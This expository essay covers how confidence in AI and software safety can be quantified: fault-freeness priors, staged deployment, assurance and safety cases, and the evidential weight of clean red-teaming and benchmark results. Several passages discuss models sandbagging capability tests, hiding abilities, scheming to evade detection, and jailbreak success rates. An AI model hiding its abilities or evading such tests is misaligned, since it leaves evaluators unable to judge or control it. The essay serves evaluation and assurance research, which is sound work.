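Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose an explanation. The aviation standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and only 26 for a much less critical level. Most of the work consists of examining requirements, designs and code without running them, so it cannot measure a failure rate. On their account, it makes regulators more confident that the software contains no fault that could cause a serious failure. If *F* is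 the probability that it has no such fault, and *q* is its chance of failing on each flight if it does have one, the probability of *n* flights without a failure is

*F* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks as the number of flights grows, but *F* stays the same. A regulator who is 99% confident that the software has no serious faults can therefore be at least 99% confident that it will never fail seriously.

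Few people would accept that argument alone. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine a regulator who is 90% confident that the software has no serious faults, but who admits that if it does have one, it might fail on 1% of flights. Test flights are useful here because they make such a high rate unlikely. The least favourable possibility is then a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far and common enough to cause trouble soon. Assuming the worst about how rare it is gives these probabilities of further operation without a failure, compared with those for an assessor who starts from ignorance:

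| Belief before the record | As long again | Ten times as long | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior knowledge | 50% | 9% | 0% |
| 50% probability of no faults | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% probability of no faults | 97% | 93% | 90% |

The conclusion depends on how *F* is estimated. One approach, described in Bloomfield and Guerra's *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, is to estimate how many faults each phase of development adds and how many it catches, and so how many remain at release. Another is to count how many similar products turned out to have no faults, though a long run without trouble doesn't prove that a product had none. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest treating such products as having a failure rate close to zero, which gives nearly the same predictions over a limited period as assuming they have no faults.

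Rushby and colleagues offered their account as a hypothesis, and proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a given set of objectives might ever fail because of a flaw those objectives cover. Their account explains how a regulator could reasonably trust software to run for far longer than it was tested, but the formula cannot show whether regulators are justified in using a figure like 99%.

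A single serious failure invalidates the argument, because it proves that the software has a fault, and the assessor has not estimated how bad a faulty version might be. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this fragility as an advantage, since engineers normally withdraw a supposedly faultless product after such a failure and look for the cause.

Nobody could believe that a large language model is free of faults in general if it sometimes gives unsafe answers to a prompt it usually handles well. It is more plausible that a model is free of one narrow kind of fault, such as the kind Anna tested for, or that a simple device guarding a complex system is free of faults. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could have a separate safety system, built without machine learning, whose only job is to bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers could check it by conventional methods.

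### Letting a small deployment earn a larger one

Rushby and colleagues point out that a regulator approving a new type of aircraft needs confidence only in, say, its first six months of service, when few are flying, rather than its whole working life. If those months pass without a serious failure, the longer record can support confidence in the next six months, when the fleet is larger. They call this "bootstrapping".

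Suppose the regulator starts with 90% confidence that the software has no serious faults, and each stage has as many flights as all the earlier flights together. Starting from 1,000 test flights, the total would pass 62 million after 16 stages. By the table above, each stage has at least a 97% chance of passing without a failure if all the earlier ones did. The chance of passing all 16 stages without a failure is at least her original 90%. This is higher than multiplying 97% by itself 16 times would suggest, because no single failure rate is the worst for every stage.

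Salako and Muhammad describe later work by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) that applies the same idea to self-driving cars. It combines rules for expanding a fleet with conservative predictions for a limited period ahead. The main benefit is that if the cars have a serious fault, it will probably be found while few of them are on the road.

Staged deployment still requires a strong prior belief. The first passengers travel when the record is shortest, so their safety depends mostly on *F*. The record also has to stay relevant as the deployment grows, which is harder to ensure if an AI developer releases a model to 1,000 volunteers before the public, or updates it between stages.

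### A developer's track record

Confidence in a new product often rests on its developer's earlier ones. To see how much this can justify, Littlewood and Strigini treat each release as an independent trial with the same unknown probability of success, where success means meeting the reliability target. If all values of that probability seem equally likely at the start, then after *n* successes in *n* releases the expected chance that the next one succeeds is

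(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Eight successful releases out of eight give 9/10, the prior confidence in the worked example above. Reaching 99% would take 98 successes in a row. A developer also has to know that the earlier releases succeeded. If the target is one failure in 10,000 uses, the rule of three requires about 30,000 failure-free uses of each release, so the 830-use test in the example could depend on about 240,000 earlier uses across the eight releases.

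Littlewood and Strigini think the formula is probably optimistic because it assumes that the new product is like the old ones. Software developers have no accepted measure of similarity. The same team may build two products with the same method and tools, but the products may solve problems of very different difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building a system that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to building one that carries out the pilot's commands electronically, and if so, how similar. Nobody can say how the answer should affect the 9/10.

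The formula would not apply if a developer started from a much stronger belief in her method. But Littlewood and Strigini describe the history of software engineering as "strewn with very strong claims" for particular methods, mostly with little evidence. They also warn that a good track record and a long test without failures together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

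### When the system or its setting changes

Similarity matters just as much when a developer wants to reuse the record of an older version. Zhao and colleagues take the cars that have covered 69 million miles without a death, which is enough for 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The company then releases a new version, and the assessor has some degree of confidence that it is no worse than the old one. Before she can make the same claim about the new version, it must cover the following distance without a death:

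| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80% confidence, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did, even though the assessor has more evidence than she started with. This is because her strong belief, that the system was probably 100 times safer than human drivers, was about the old version, and she believes in the new one only by comparison. The least favourable prior assigns the 20% doubt to the case where the new version just misses the target. If she can defend the same strong belief about the new version directly, she needs only 69 million miles for it and can ignore the old record.

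A very long record for the old version can eventually lower the confidence justified in the new one. In the least favourable case, the best explanation of such a record is that the old version was exceptionally safe and the new one is less safe.

A change of setting can be easier to handle. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an unchanged self-driving car that has driven in a city through the winter and is about to drive there in summer. In the paper's invented example, difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer. She also believes, for each season separately, that the car probably fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving situations. After 200 summer situations without a failure, she is 84% confident that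 it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 winter situations without a failure raises her confidence to about 90%.

The 1,000 winter situations count for about as much as 120 summer ones. Further winter driving would add less and less, because it cannot remove her doubt about whether the seasons are comparable. This seems a reasonable compromise between the usual practices of counting the old evidence in full and discarding it, though the figure of 120 depends entirely on the beliefs in the example.

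### Retrained models

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for future work, so their method does not yet cover a retrained model. Zhao and colleagues' method does, because they count a thoroughly retrained component as a new version. The hard part is justifying high confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one.

Zhao and colleagues warn that reliability can rise over many updates even though some of them lower it. A history of improvement therefore does not justify confidence that the latest version is no worse than the one before. If the latest update lowered reliability, a forecast based on the trend would not show this until the next failure. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large conventional programs eventually reach a point where another fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. An assessor of a system in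 that state could hardly be more than about 50% confident that the next version is no worse.

Zhao and colleagues suggest supporting the belief that an update made nothing worse by testing each version in simulators before release, building libraries of regression tests (which check that a new version still handles cases the old one got right), and restricting the training process. These would help, but regression tests can find only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to include. If a developer relied on her track record of updates instead, and started from ignorance, she would need 98 updates in a row that made nothing worse before she could be 99% confident about the next. To show that an update hadn't made rare failures more common, she would need a long record for every version, which is the work she hoped to avoid by reusing the old version's record.

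It may be more practical to leave one part of the system alone. If a separate safety system prevents most accidents and never changes, Zhao and colleagues think the overall accident rate may stay roughly constant as the model changes. An assessor could then treat the combined record as a first approximation. But retraining may change the failures that the safety system has to catch. An unchanged safety system that stopped 99% of the old model's dangerous mistakes might stop far fewer of the new model's.

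## How an assurance argument supports a claim

An assurance case is a structured argument that uses evidence to support a claim about a system. When the claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. They write these arguments because no single calculation can show that a safety system will still work after the model it guards has changed. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and the method has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

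### From a top claim to evidence

An assurance case starts with a top claim, which is usually too general to test, and breaks it into smaller and smaller subclaims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it directly. Every step needs a reason why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. For example, "we have dealt with hazards A, B and C" shows that a system is safe only if there are no other hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a condition a side-claim.

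An assurance argument also separates what a piece of evidence measures from what people want to learn from it. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines, because planes with heavy engine damage had mostly not come back. The hole counts were accurate, but it would have been a mistake to infer from them that the fuselage most needed armour.

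### A worked example

Suppose Anna wants to claim that her model cannot give substantial help with cyberattacks. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) outline an argument for this kind of claim about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They call it an inability argument because it aims to show that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards.

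Anna first has to define "substantial help". In the template, a model gives too much help if a technical non-expert who uses it can perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. She then chooses a scenario with an attacker, a method and a target. In her scenario, a non-expert tries to find and exploit weaknesses in the software that runs critical national infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest harmful scenarios, since a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

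She cannot let the model attack a real power station, so she uses "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a prepared computer system. Say that there are 40 puzzles, that apprentices solve 12 of them on average, and that Anna's model solves five. Her argument then looks like this:

| Claim | What the claim depends on | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
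| The model cannot give substantial help with cyberattacks | Anna has covered every scenario that matters | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| It cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level in the chosen scenario | The puzzles predict success in real attacks | Anna's team chose puzzles that the model does badly |
| It cannot solve 12 of the puzzles | The test drew out the model's full ability | Attackers have better tools or training data |
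| It solved five puzzles in the test | The team ran and graded the test correctly | The grading program missed some solutions |

Each defeater in the table is an objection that would undermine part of the argument if it were true. The bottom claim is the easiest to defend, because an independent reviewer can check the records. The claim above it depends on how hard Anna's team tried to improve the model's performance. Goemans and colleagues say the most demanding standard involves improving the prompts, adding tools such as a web browser, and training the model further on examples, until no known method is likely to bring a large improvement. The team also has to consider whether the model did badly on purpose. Anna has some margin for error, since attackers would have to more than double the model's score to reach the apprentices' level.

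This example covers only one familiar kind of attack. Developers cannot write tests for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. But new attacks may do damage before anyone notices them, and a developer may hesitate to withdraw a profitable product. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, it cannot take back the copies.

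An inability argument also stops working once a model has the ability in question. The developer must then argue that safeguards will prevent the harm, or that the model can be trusted not to cause it.

### Eliminative argument

One way to build confidence in a case is to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it, and remove them one by one. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that people could establish a theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) applies this idea to engineering and describes three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater shows that the claim is false, as when a non-expert uses Anna's model to break into a real power station. An undermining defeater gives a reason to doubt the evidence, such as that the test used an older version of the model. An undercutting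 defeater gives a reason to doubt the reasoning, such as that good puzzle scores do not predict success in real attacks.

Goodenough and colleagues illustrate the method with a program made of four blocks of code. They want to show that no block contains an error that causes a failure every time the block runs. A successful test that runs three of the blocks removes three of the four possible rebutting defeaters. They write the result as 3/4 and call it a Baconian probability.

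Here, 3/4 means that someone has removed three of the four identified reasons for doubt, not that the claim is 75% likely to be true. Nor can 2/4 be shortened to 1/2, because two doubts remain in the first case and only one in the second. The list of doubts may also grow, for instance if somebody points out that the program has a fifth block.

The count of removed defeaters shows what work remains, but it can be a poor guide to confidence. Suppose a case has ten possible defeaters. Nine are easy to remove and have a 0.1% chance each of being true, while the tenth has a 20% chance. A developer who removes the nine easy ones can report 9/10 even though nearly all the original doubt remains. Removing only the tenth would give 1/10 but leave less than 1% doubt.

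*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether removing a defeater should raise confidence above its original level or merely restore it. Bayes' rule suggests that the answer depends on what the assessor believed before. If she had never thought of the problem, learning of it should lower her confidence, and a good answer should roughly restore it. If she already suspected the problem, ruling it out should raise her confidence above its original level. A search that turns up no serious defeaters is strong evidence only if it would probably have found one if there were one.

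### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, combines the search for defeaters with stricter rules of logic. Its main requirement is that the argument be sound. If the subclaims and side-claim at each step are true, the claim above them must also be true, and reviewers must find good reasons to believe every step and every piece of evidence.

Many arguments are looser than this. A developer might say that low puzzle scores "strongly suggest" that a model cannot help real attackers. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that such a step is either a fallacy or missing some subclaims, and that the gap may hide a safety flaw. Anna can close the gap by adding the side-claim that the puzzles predict success in real attacks. The side-claim may still be false, but reviewers can now see it and challenge it.

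By Bloomfield and Rushby's standard, the reasons in an assurance case are good enough when its authors have considered objections so thoroughly that they are confident no credible new information would change the decision. Some doubt can remain, as long as the authors have identified it and are confident that it would not matter. They can stop working on the case once it meets this standard.

Anyone who doubts part of the argument can attach that doubt to it as a defeater. Until somebody resolves the defeater, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. One unresolved question about how Anna's team graded the puzzles would therefore leave her top claim unsupported. If the defeater turns out to be true, she has to change the argument or the model. If it is false, she records why, so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can find the answer.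 A true defeater does not by itself show that the top claim is false, because the puzzles could be unrealistic and the model still harmless.

Authors sometimes accept a doubt. They must then show that its risk, given how likely they are to be wrong and the worst that could follow, is below an agreed threshold. They also have to watch for small doubts that add up. For example, an automatic code checker may leave some questions for human reviewers, who occasionally make mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten such questions might be acceptable but 100 might not.

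The method makes it harder to hide a weak step, but people still have to judge which new information would be credible, and they can judge only the possibilities they have thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby also say that justified confidence requires a "near-complete understanding" of how a system works. Their paper is mainly about conventional systems such as flight controls, which engineers can hope to understand that well. Nobody understands a large language model that well, so an assurance case for one has to depend more on tests, and the people who write it will have more trouble showing that they have found every important doubt.

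### When the argument itself is wrong

A case may contain a mistake that every reviewer has missed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why this matters for very strong claims. Suppose a report estimates that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Writing *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound, the overall probability is

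P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The second term is then 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. If the reader doesn't know what would happen if the argument were flawed, and assumes the catastrophe would happen, the overall chance is about 1 in 1,000.

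An argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong cannot by itself show that a catastrophe has only a 1 in a billion chance of happening. To get near that figure, the reader would also need to know, from another source, that the catastrophe has at most about a 1 in a million chance of happening if the argument is wrong. A second argument with different weak points could help, but how much it helps has to be calculated separately.

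The figure of 1 in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model that estimated journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, although physics papers may have fewer errors than medical ones.

The main example is an influential safety analysis done before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States. It estimated that the chance of the collider producing a kind of matter that could destroy the Earth was less than two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the analysis was meant to measure.

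The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in its safety argument that experts had missed, even though the planet's survival was at stake. The argument had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence that such disasters are rare, but people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. The flaw did no harm, and their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

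*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) raises the same concern about a later collider, the Large Hadron Collider. A physicist had put the probability that it would cause a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that the reasoning behind that number contains a mistake is vastly greater than the number.

Correcting a flaw can lower a moderate risk estimate as easily as raise it, but when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any correction will raise it. Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may be wrong, and work out what follows if there is a 90% chance that readers should take the original one-in-a-billion figure at face value. The overall estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the original.

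A small chance of a hidden mistake makes little difference to a modest claim. If Anna is only 95% confident that her model cannot help attackers, an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake hardly changes her confidence. It would matter a great deal if she claimed that her model had a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster.

### Putting numbers on a cyber case

In practice, the doubts in an AI safety case may be much larger than 1 in 1,000. Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to the part of Goemans and colleagues' template about new kinds of attack. They considered the claim that a developer would detect such an attack and take its model offline within seven days. This allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut down the model. The argument has three pieces of evidence and four side-claims, and all seven have to hold.

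Barrett and colleagues gave the elements invented confidence levels of between 60% and 90%. Multiplying these gave about 17% confidence in the claim. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gave zero. For either method to give 95%, each element would need about 99.3% confidence. Doubts also accumulate as a case grows. Multiplying the confidence levels of 50 elements, each at 99.3%, would give only about 70%.

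They then looked for a repeatable way to estimate such numbers. They had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old language model, play experts in different fields and revise their estimates over up to five rounds. The panel estimated the chance that each of the eight defeaters in the cyber template was true. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the worry that developers have incentives not to shut a model down. The estimate for the eighth, that a model might hide its abilities even when developers train it to reveal them, was 19%. Barrett and colleagues expected that developers could deal with most of these defeaters by doing more work on the case.

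Repeating the procedure ten times gave similar answers, with standard deviations of four to seven percentage points. But the same model played every expert, so any mistake it tended to make could affect all 50 answers. The panel's probabilities had also been better calibrated than the forecasting site Metaculus's own forecasts on 100 of the site's questions. Those questions had known answers, but nobody may ever find out whether some defeaters are true. The results show that the procedure is repeatable, but they do not show that its estimates for a safety case are right.

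Both methods of combining the numbers also tend to give a more thorough case a lower score, because adding a claim with any doubt lowers the total. Deleting part of the argument, along with its evidence, raises the score. In August 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either method for general use, because they had developed new ones that take into account why the subclaims support the claim above them. The 99.3% figure is therefore best read as an illustration of how doubts build up when every element has to hold.

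Other methods have also fared poorly. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a study in which Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in assurance cases and got implausible results from all of them by changing details in the proposals' own examples. Practitioners seem to share these doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with assurance cases, of whom 13 viewed such calculations negatively and only one viewed them positively.

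Some doubts are hard to quantify. For example, a developer might fail to notice a new kind of attack. Assurance 2.0 requires someone to assess the risk this poses, which means estimating the likelihood and damage of an attack nobody has imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers could put more effort into making systems resilient to surprises, but they do not work out how to argue that this resilience would be enough.

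They still think the exercise is worthwhile, because it makes people state their doubts and decide which to deal with first. Like Bloomfield and Rushby, they think the numbers are better for comparing two versions of an argument than for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

### The dispute over safety cases for frontier AI

Supporters of safety cases for frontier AI make fairly modest claims for them. Goemans and colleagues note that developers already argue from test results to safety, usually without spelling out the steps. Writing the steps down lets other people see which ones they disagree with. Goemans and colleagues expect even imperfect cases to make decisions more rigorous, but say that their template does not guarantee safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes a similar sketch and warns that such a case might not be sufficient or sound even for models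 of the near future.

Feakins and colleagues support the idea of safety cases for AI but think that AI researchers have adopted the name without enough of the method. AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing to their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues reply that this history is a good reason to use safety cases for AI only if AI researchers also adopt the methods those industries rely on.

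The main complaint from Feakins and colleagues is that many AI safety cases concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release, whereas engineers in older industries develop a safety case from the start of a system's development until it goes out of use. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout development, not because the aircraft pass tests such as having birds fired at their engines.

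They also find technical errors. In the cyber template, for example, the claim about new kinds of attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain the connection. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that merely approves a decision. An official review made the same criticism of the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft.

The missing argument is easy to add, and Barrett and colleagues' seven-day version supplies some of it. The complaint about timing is more serious, because a case that starts with the finished model leaves out most of the evidence about how people built it, and testing alone can rarely make up for that. This complaint applies less to the period after release, since the cyber template includes monitoring and an emergency plan.

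Feakins and colleagues would start by listing the ways a system could cause harm. Developers would remove the hazards they could and reduce the rest, and a named person or body would take responsibility for accepting the remaining risk. For example, a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers cannot remove all the relevant knowledge from its training data, so they might train it to refuse dangerous requests, then to reason about safety rules before it answers, and record what risk is left.

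Feakins and colleagues' own example is a short outline of a case covering weapons knowledge and "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Its evidence comes from published research on various models. The outline shows how developers could organise such a case, but not how much confidence a complete one would justify. Feakins and colleagues also give some credit to the work they criticise, calling it "a valuable way of thinking about deployment-related risks".

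Some AI safety researchers doubt that companies will produce strong cases when the stakes are highest. They have in mind the claim that a future system, one that outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work, is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. To support that claim, a company would have to show that the most capable governments could not steal the model, and that the model either was not scheming or could do little harm if it was.

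The second task would be hard even if encouraging early results lowered the probability of scheming to 3%. To reach 0.25%, the company would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 0.08. A test that never raised false alarms would have to catch about 92% of scheming models to provide this, even though they might be trying to evade it, so the company might be unable to show that the model is safe even if it is.

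On this view, most companies would release the system anyway, because a convincing case could take years and a company that waited for one would fall behind its competitors. A company that considers itself more careful than the others might even believe that falling behind would make the world more dangerous. Government action or an agreement among the leading companies could change these incentives, and a claim that allowed a 5% risk would be easier to support. Researchers who expect neither governments nor companies to act in time tend to prefer tests that could produce clear evidence of danger. They think such evidence is more likely to change what companies do than a safety case that nobody manages to complete.

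## What red teaming shows when it finds nothing

If a red team gets a model to give working instructions for a nerve agent, the model is clearly dangerous. A failed attempt is harder to interpret. Its value as evidence of safety depends mostly on how much more often the team would have succeeded against an unsafe model than against a safe one.

### Finding faults and estimating safety

Developers use red teams to find faults they can fix and to estimate how safe a system is. A single example proves that a fault exists. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this use of red teaming an "existence proof". Following hunches, returning to weak spots and dropping ideas that are not working all help testers find such examples. To estimate a failure rate, testers have to decide in advance which attacks to sample and what counts as success, and then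 record every attempt, successful or not.

A red team can be very good at finding faults and still learn little about how safe the model is. Suppose two teams test different models, each team finds 20 jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards), and the developers fix them all. The teams would write much the same report even if one model had 22 jailbreaks to begin with and now has two, while the other had 2,000 and now has 1,980.

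Retesting repaired faults covers only known attacks, so it doesn't show whether other attacks would work. OpenAI checks GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, but it also ran new rounds of automated red teaming to look for others.

A second team might also get a different result from the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the outcome can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. It warns that a red team's failure to find risks does not mean the risks are low.

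### The weight of a clean result

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, published in July 2026, Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs works out how much a clean result should change an assessor's confidence. The simplest case is a benchmark, a fixed list of harmful requests that testers put to a model once each. Suppose an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to a fraction *u* of such requests, and a safe model to a smaller fraction *s*. If the trials are independent, the likelihood ratio of a clean result on *n* prompts is

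[(1 − *u*) / (1 − *s*)]ⁿ.

When both rates are small, this is close to exp(−*n*(*u* − *s*)). Here *n*(*u* − *s*) is how many more failures, on average, the test would provoke from the unsafe model than from the safe one. If that number is far below one, a clean result provides almost no evidence that the model is safe.

Kaur's main example has 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the exact form of the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, on its rate of harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would still have a 59% chance of passing.

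To calculate the likelihood ratio, an assessor also has to decide how often a safe model would fail. Kaur mostly assumes that it fails half as often as the unsafe one, since a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim. On that assumption, 520 prompts give these figures:

| Failure rate of the unsafe model | Its chance of a clean result | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Likelihood ratio of exactly one failure |
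|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 200 | 7% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 0.997 | 1.99 |

The "half the rate" assumption has a large effect on these figures. If a safe model never fails, it always passes, so the likelihood ratio is the unsafe model's chance of passing. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, that is 0.59 instead of 0.77. Someone who starts with a 20% belief that the model is unsafe would lower it to 13% after a clean result, instead of 16%. Reaching any given likelihood ratio would also take about half as many prompts.

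Both comparisons are legitimate, but for different questions. A developer who wants to know whether a new model is safer than the last one can reasonably compare an unsafe rate with half that rate. Anna wants to know whether a serious fault is present, so she should compare the unsafe rate with zero, or with her test's false alarm rate.

The unsafe rate, *u*, is also an assumption. Kaur takes harm rates from published estimates and admits that these are sparse. But *u* in the formula is the rate the assessor wants to rule out, so it should depend on what rate would be unacceptable. A developer who sets *u* at 1 in 100 can report a likelihood ratio of 0.07 from 520 clean prompts, while one who would be alarmed by a rate of 1 in 10,000 gets 0.97 from the same prompts. Kaur writes that a laboratory testing for a harm with a rate of 1% may claim a tenfold shift towards safety, which seems right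 only if a much lower rate would be acceptable.

Kaur also calculates where benchmarks stop being useful, assuming that a laboratory can run at most 100,000 independent prompts and that a safe model fails half as often as an unsafe one. If an unsafe model would fail on fewer than about 1 in 72,000 prompts, a clean result cannot even halve the odds that the tested model is unsafe. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends that laboratories stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. Kaur does not claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is this rare, because nobody has good measurements. Cheaper testing would also raise the 100,000-prompt limit.

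### When one failure outweighs a clean result

In the table, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result when the harm is rare. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 100,000, a clean result leaves the odds almost unchanged, while one failure nearly doubles them. The two are equally strong at an unsafe rate of about 1 in 750. That rate falls as the number of prompts grows, to about 1 in 144,000 at 100,000 prompts.

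For more common harms, Kaur finds that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. If an unsafe model fails on 1 in 100 prompts, a clean result is 1.4 times as strong, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. At that rate, both results are evidence that the model is safe. In 520 prompts an unsafe model would fail about five times and a safe one two or three times, and a single failure is fewer than either. The unsafe rate has to be between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375 for a single failure to count against the model but less strongly than a clean result would count for it.

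Even this depends on the assumption that safe models sometimes fail. If a safe model would never give working instructions for a nerve agent, one genuine example proves that a model is unsafe, even if it refused the other 519 times. The "half the rate" comparison suits milder harms that even acceptable models occasionally cause.

Kaur treats whether a model can produce a harmful output at all as a separate question. If testers reproduce such an output, and their procedure would falsely flag a model incapable of it 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 100. A clean benchmark result has a ratio close to 1 on this question, because even a capable model would rarely produce the output without a good attack. Comparing the 100 with the 0.77 in the table would exaggerate the value of a failure as evidence, because the 100 concerns whether a model can produce the output and the 0.77 concerns how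 often it does.

### Telling safe models from unsafe ones

A skilled team that adapts its attacks to the model can learn much more than a fixed list of prompts would show. The formula for Anna's test applies again, with *c* and *f* now the chances that a red-team campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and a safe one. After *n* independent campaigns without success, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − *c*) / (1 − *f*)]ⁿ.

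Kaur gives some invented examples:

| Success against unsafe models | Success against safe models | Failed campaigns | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 90% | Any number | 1 |

In the first row, a single failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000. Five failed campaigns by the team in the middle rows are slightly weaker evidence than that one. The team in the last row is as good at breaking unsafe models as the team in the first, but its failure is no evidence of safety. It breaks nearly everything it attacks, so a failure is probably due to the team performing poorly in that campaign.

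A team that reports only a 90% success rate has therefore left out half of what an assessor needs. The success rate against unsafe models has to be measured on positive controls, which are models known to have the fault. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them. The rate against safe models is harder to measure, because someone first has to establish that a model is safe. If an assessor can only put an upper limit on *f*, using that limit in the formula errs on the side of caution.

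### One campaign is one trial

Suppose an expert sends a model 100 messages, choosing each based on the replies so far. Kaur counts this as one trial because the messages are not independent, and the expert may spend 90 of them on an approach that was never going to work. A second trial has to start over with a different expert or a new random seed, with nothing carried over. Kaur thinks the most likely misuse of the method is counting each message as a separate trial to make a result look stronger.

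Restarting does not guarantee independence, though. Suppose a campaign misses one unsafe model in ten because those models have a weakness that nobody on the team knows how to exploit. If the team runs the campaign five times, it will miss the same models every time. The formula gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing an unsafe model in all five runs, but the actual chance stays at 10% unless a new expert brings different ideas.

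### What an attack success rate measures

An attack's success rate is often less informative than it looks. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study in which a new attack scored 89% against a model and an older one scored 31%. The new attack had 392 tries at each harmful request and chose the most promising answer, while the older one had a single final try. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try will work at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. Much of the difference may therefore come from the scoring.

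They then tried the simplest attack of all, sending each of 160 plain requests 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta that they had set to give highly random answers. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 more sophisticated attacks had an 88% success rate on the same model, but a different person or program judged which answers were harmful.

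Repetition matters for clean results too. If each prompt in a benchmark has a 0.5% chance of working, a test that tries 520 of them once each would come back clean about 7% of the time, so a clean result does not rule out that rate at the 95% level. An attacker who tried one of those prompts 392 times would succeed about 86% of the time. A developer worried about persistent attackers therefore has to test repeated attempts at the same prompt.

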